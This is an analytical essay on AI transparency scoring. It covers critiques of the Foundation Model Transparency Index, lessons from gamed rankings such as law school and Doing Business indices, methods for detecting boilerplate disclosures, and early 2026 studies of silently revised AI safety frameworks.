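Lambert and three co-authors published the fullest criticism of the FMTI, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), in the same month as the index's first edition. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open models, hosts a revised version.

EleutherAI's main criticism is that the index measures how well a company has documented a commercial product. Many items concern terms of service, user bans and appeals, which make sense for a paid service but not for a research model that anyone can download. EleutherAI counts more than ten items that couldn't apply to BLOOM-Z, a model from an open scientific collaboration. By contrast, releasing a model's weights and training data, which most researchers consider the core of transparency, earns three points out of 100.

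The critics also predicted box-ticking. They called the index "pay-to-win" because a rich company could hire people to write a paragraph for every item without saying anything serious, while a small laboratory couldn't afford to. They noted that OpenAI received half of the points for methods and basic model information even though, in their view, it had revealed nothing significant about how it built GPT-4.

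When the critics rescored BLOOM-Z, they gave it 85%, compared with 53% in the FMTI. That gap is far larger than the differences between the FMTI's own two scorers. It comes from different decisions about which documents count and how to treat items that don't apply, and from what the critics call plain errors in the FMTI's scoring, such as overlooking a paper that the model's documentation links to. But the critics weren't neutral scorers, because they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. Two of the FMTI's authors also had ties to the collaboration that built BLOOM-Z.

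The FMTI team answered some of this in correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, pointing out that openly releasing weights helps a developer meet six items. EleutherAI replied that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had received five of those six points. EleutherAI did correct its first version, which had overlooked the point that the index awards specifically for open weights, and lowered its own score for BLOOM-Z from 87% to 85%.

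The best argument against calling the index pay-to-win is that the richest companies did not get the top scores in later years. StarCoder, an open model from a research collaboration between BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, had the highest score in 2024, 85, and earned every upstream point. In 2025 Writer and AI21 Labs beat Google, Amazon and Meta by at least 25 points. Open weights are also a poor substitute for documentation, since someone who downloads a model still can't see what data went into it. Effort does raise scores, though, as the gap between company-written and team-written reports suggests, and a large company that wanted a higher score could easily fund the work.

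EleutherAI also worried that an item on detecting AI-generated text would tempt companies to oversell detectors that don't work. But OpenAI's only new disclosure in 2024, made in response to this item, was that it had withdrawn its detector because it was inaccurate.

The team has since adopted several of the critics' suggestions, though the critique may not have been the reason. The critics complained that developers who rent computing power may not know their energy use, and the 2025 rules allow for that. They also asked how much scores moved in negotiations with companies, and Wan and colleagues now report the average change. Lambert was one of three outside reviewers of the 2025 items. The criticism of how items are weighted still stands, because releasing a model's weights earns one direct point, the same as publishing an organisation chart.

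### Law schools, governments and annual reports

The FMTI is young and its stakes are modest. Older rankings show what organisations do when more depends on the result.

In 2007 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder published a study of how American law schools responded to the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, based largely on interviews with deans and staff. The magazine counted the admission test scores of full-time students, so some schools moved applicants with weaker scores into part-time programmes. It calculated the student-teacher ratio in the autumn, so some deans encouraged teachers to take their leave in the spring. Schools also shifted scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, which changed who could afford to attend. The first two responses resemble relocation, because the school rearranged what it already had. The scholarship change is closer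 to Power's second outcome, in which the measure reshapes the work.

AI companies can respond to a disclosure score much more easily than law schools can to a ranking, because a company may only have to rewrite a paragraph, while a school has to admit different students or move them around.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The Bank asked experts how long procedures such as getting a construction permit should take under the law. In 2015 the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared these answers with surveys of firms that had been through the procedures, and found that the legal times were a poor guide to the times firms reported. A government could therefore improve its rank by changing the written rules, even if officials ignored them. The index also covered only one or two cities per country,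 so reforms in Delhi and Mumbai alone could raise India's rank.

Scorers can also come under pressure. The World Bank ended its Doing Business index in 2021, after an outside law firm reported that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from superiors. The changes kept China in 78th place; without them it would have ranked 85th. The FMTI's exchanges with companies are a legitimate way to correct mistakes, but they give companies a similar opportunity to lobby. Publishing the marks from before and after these exchanges would make undue influence easier to spot.

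Mandatory company reports are the closest match to model reports, because both are mainly text. American listed companies have had to describe their main risks in their annual reports since 2005. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found in 2017 that the median annual report had grown from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. The text had also become more repetitive and less specific, with more standard phrases that many companies share. New requirements explained much of the growth. Lawyers have good reason to prefer this style, because warning of every conceivable risk makes a company harder to sue.

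A checklist can acquire such stakes even if its authors never wanted a ranking. *Uses and misuses of the STROBE statement* (da Costa et al., 2011) examined how other papers used STROBE, the reporting guideline for observational studies. Researchers reporting their own observational studies mostly used it as intended, but people writing systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, commonly used it to judge how well those studies had been conducted. This gives researchers a reason to mention every item, whether or not their study handled it well. The same could happen to STREAM, even though its authors warn against such use.

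### Detecting box-ticking

A scorer who sees only whether an item is met can't tell the three responses apart. Several methods could help, but companies could learn to defeat most of them.

The simplest is to look for text that developers reuse. Software can split two passages into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and calculate

$$J = \frac{\text{sequences that appear in both passages}}{\text{sequences that appear in either passage}}$$

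If each passage has 200 different sequences and they share 150, $J$ is 150/250, or 0.6. An analyst could compare a company's card with its previous card, other companies' cards, and the scorecard's examples of good answers. These comparisons would reveal the sentence about intellectual property that appears on 27 items in Anthropic's FMTI report.

Reuse is only a reason to look more closely. A company that hasn't changed its data deletion policy has no reason to reword its description of it. IBM copied the format of the FMTI's examples but filled in its own figures, which is how a standard form is meant to be used. A company could also lower $J$ without changing the content by having a language model reword every passage.

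Another method measures how specific the text is. In 2016 the accounting researchers Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu counted the names, numbers, dates and places in companies' descriptions of their risks and divided the count by the number of words. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific descriptions. This suggests that investors learned more from them, although the companies may have differed in other ways.

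Counting names and numbers can misjudge how specific an answer is. AI21 Labs' disclosure on computing hardware became less precise between 2024 and 2025, but its 2025 answer contains about twice as many names and numbers, so a plain count would rate it as more specific. Dividing by length corrects this, but then a developer can raise its score by cutting useful explanation. A better test would check whether the answer gives the quantity that the item concerns, and how precisely.

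Scorers could also keep some items secret until after companies have published. If companies are becoming more open in general, their scores should rise on the secret items too. Box-ticking should raise only the announced ones:

$$\text{gap} = \text{rise on announced items} - \text{rise on unannounced items}$$

Suppose scores rise from 40% to 70% on the announced items and from 40% to 45% on the unannounced ones. Most of the improvement is then confined to what companies knew the scorers would check. It may still consist of real disclosures, so someone would have to read the answers to find out. With 20 unannounced items and 13 companies, chance would typically move the average on those items by 4 or 5 points between two years if the marks were independent. The 25-point gap between the two increases is clearly larger than that. For a single company, chance would typically move the average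 by about 16 points, which is too much to judge the company by its gap.

If the items are secret, companies can't know what information to supply, so secret items work only when scorers search public documents, as they did in the FMTI's first edition. It would also be unfair to punish a company under a law whose requirements it couldn't read. A compromise is to publish a pool of 200 items and draw a different 70 each year, so that companies have to prepare for the whole pool. A fixed core of items, used every year alongside these, would allow comparison over time.

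The most direct test of a company's answer to an item is to show it to half of a group of readers, then ask all of them a question that the item is supposed to settle, such as which tasks the developer trained the model to do well. If both halves do equally well, readers learned nothing new from the company's answer. An answer like "text generation" would surely fail. This test would be the hardest for companies to pass without informing anyone, but it needs new readers for every item, so scorers would probably have to use it on only a sample of items. Language models would be cheaper than human readers, though their training data might already contain the answer to the question.

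### The first evidence from 2026

The legal duties in California and the EU could produce far more box-ticking than a voluntary index, because companies can't opt out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, judged it too early to assess in detail how such rules affect companies' risk management. No published study appears to have measured boilerplate in the model reports that SB 53 has required since January.

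The same rules also cover the policies known as safety frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each important change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn of it. The accounts failed to clearly identify 64% of these changes (95% interval 59% to 69%). The figure was 30% under a more lenient standard that accepted a mention of the general subject.

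By the strict measure, developers failed to announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Developers who listed more separate changes in their accounts left fewer out. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification when it makes a material change to its framework, but not a list of what it changed, so a developer can comply with a few paragraphs of general reasons. In its framework for complying with such laws, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days, in almost the same words as the statute. The company has published a list of changes across four versions of that document, but it has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders can't check the list.

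Zhu's figures depend on difficult judgements. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had more framework versions in the collection than any other developer. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 decisions, and no other person coded the texts independently. Three repeat runs by the model agreed fairly well on whether a developer had announced a change (0.76 to 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa), but runs of the same model can make the same mistakes. Zhu reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. This figure probably overstates the overall trend, because it leaves out new commitments and counts any change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening.

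Companies may also ignore a duty to disclose. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) checked whether data brokers, which buy and sell personal information, had published the numbers of privacy requests that California law requires. Only 9% reported all five types of request, and the best-reported type appeared in just over half of cases. The brokers had more than three years' notice, although the second check came only 45 days after the deadline. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* suggests that AI developers might also fail to disclose their training data, because the penalty for not disclosing may be smaller than the copyright or privacy liability that honest disclosure would create.

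Researchers studying the new model reports will therefore need to count the missing reports as well as those that contain little information. They will also need saved copies. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced the text of a framework under the same web address or version label. Without a saved copy, a researcher who started after the change would have nothing to compare the new text with.
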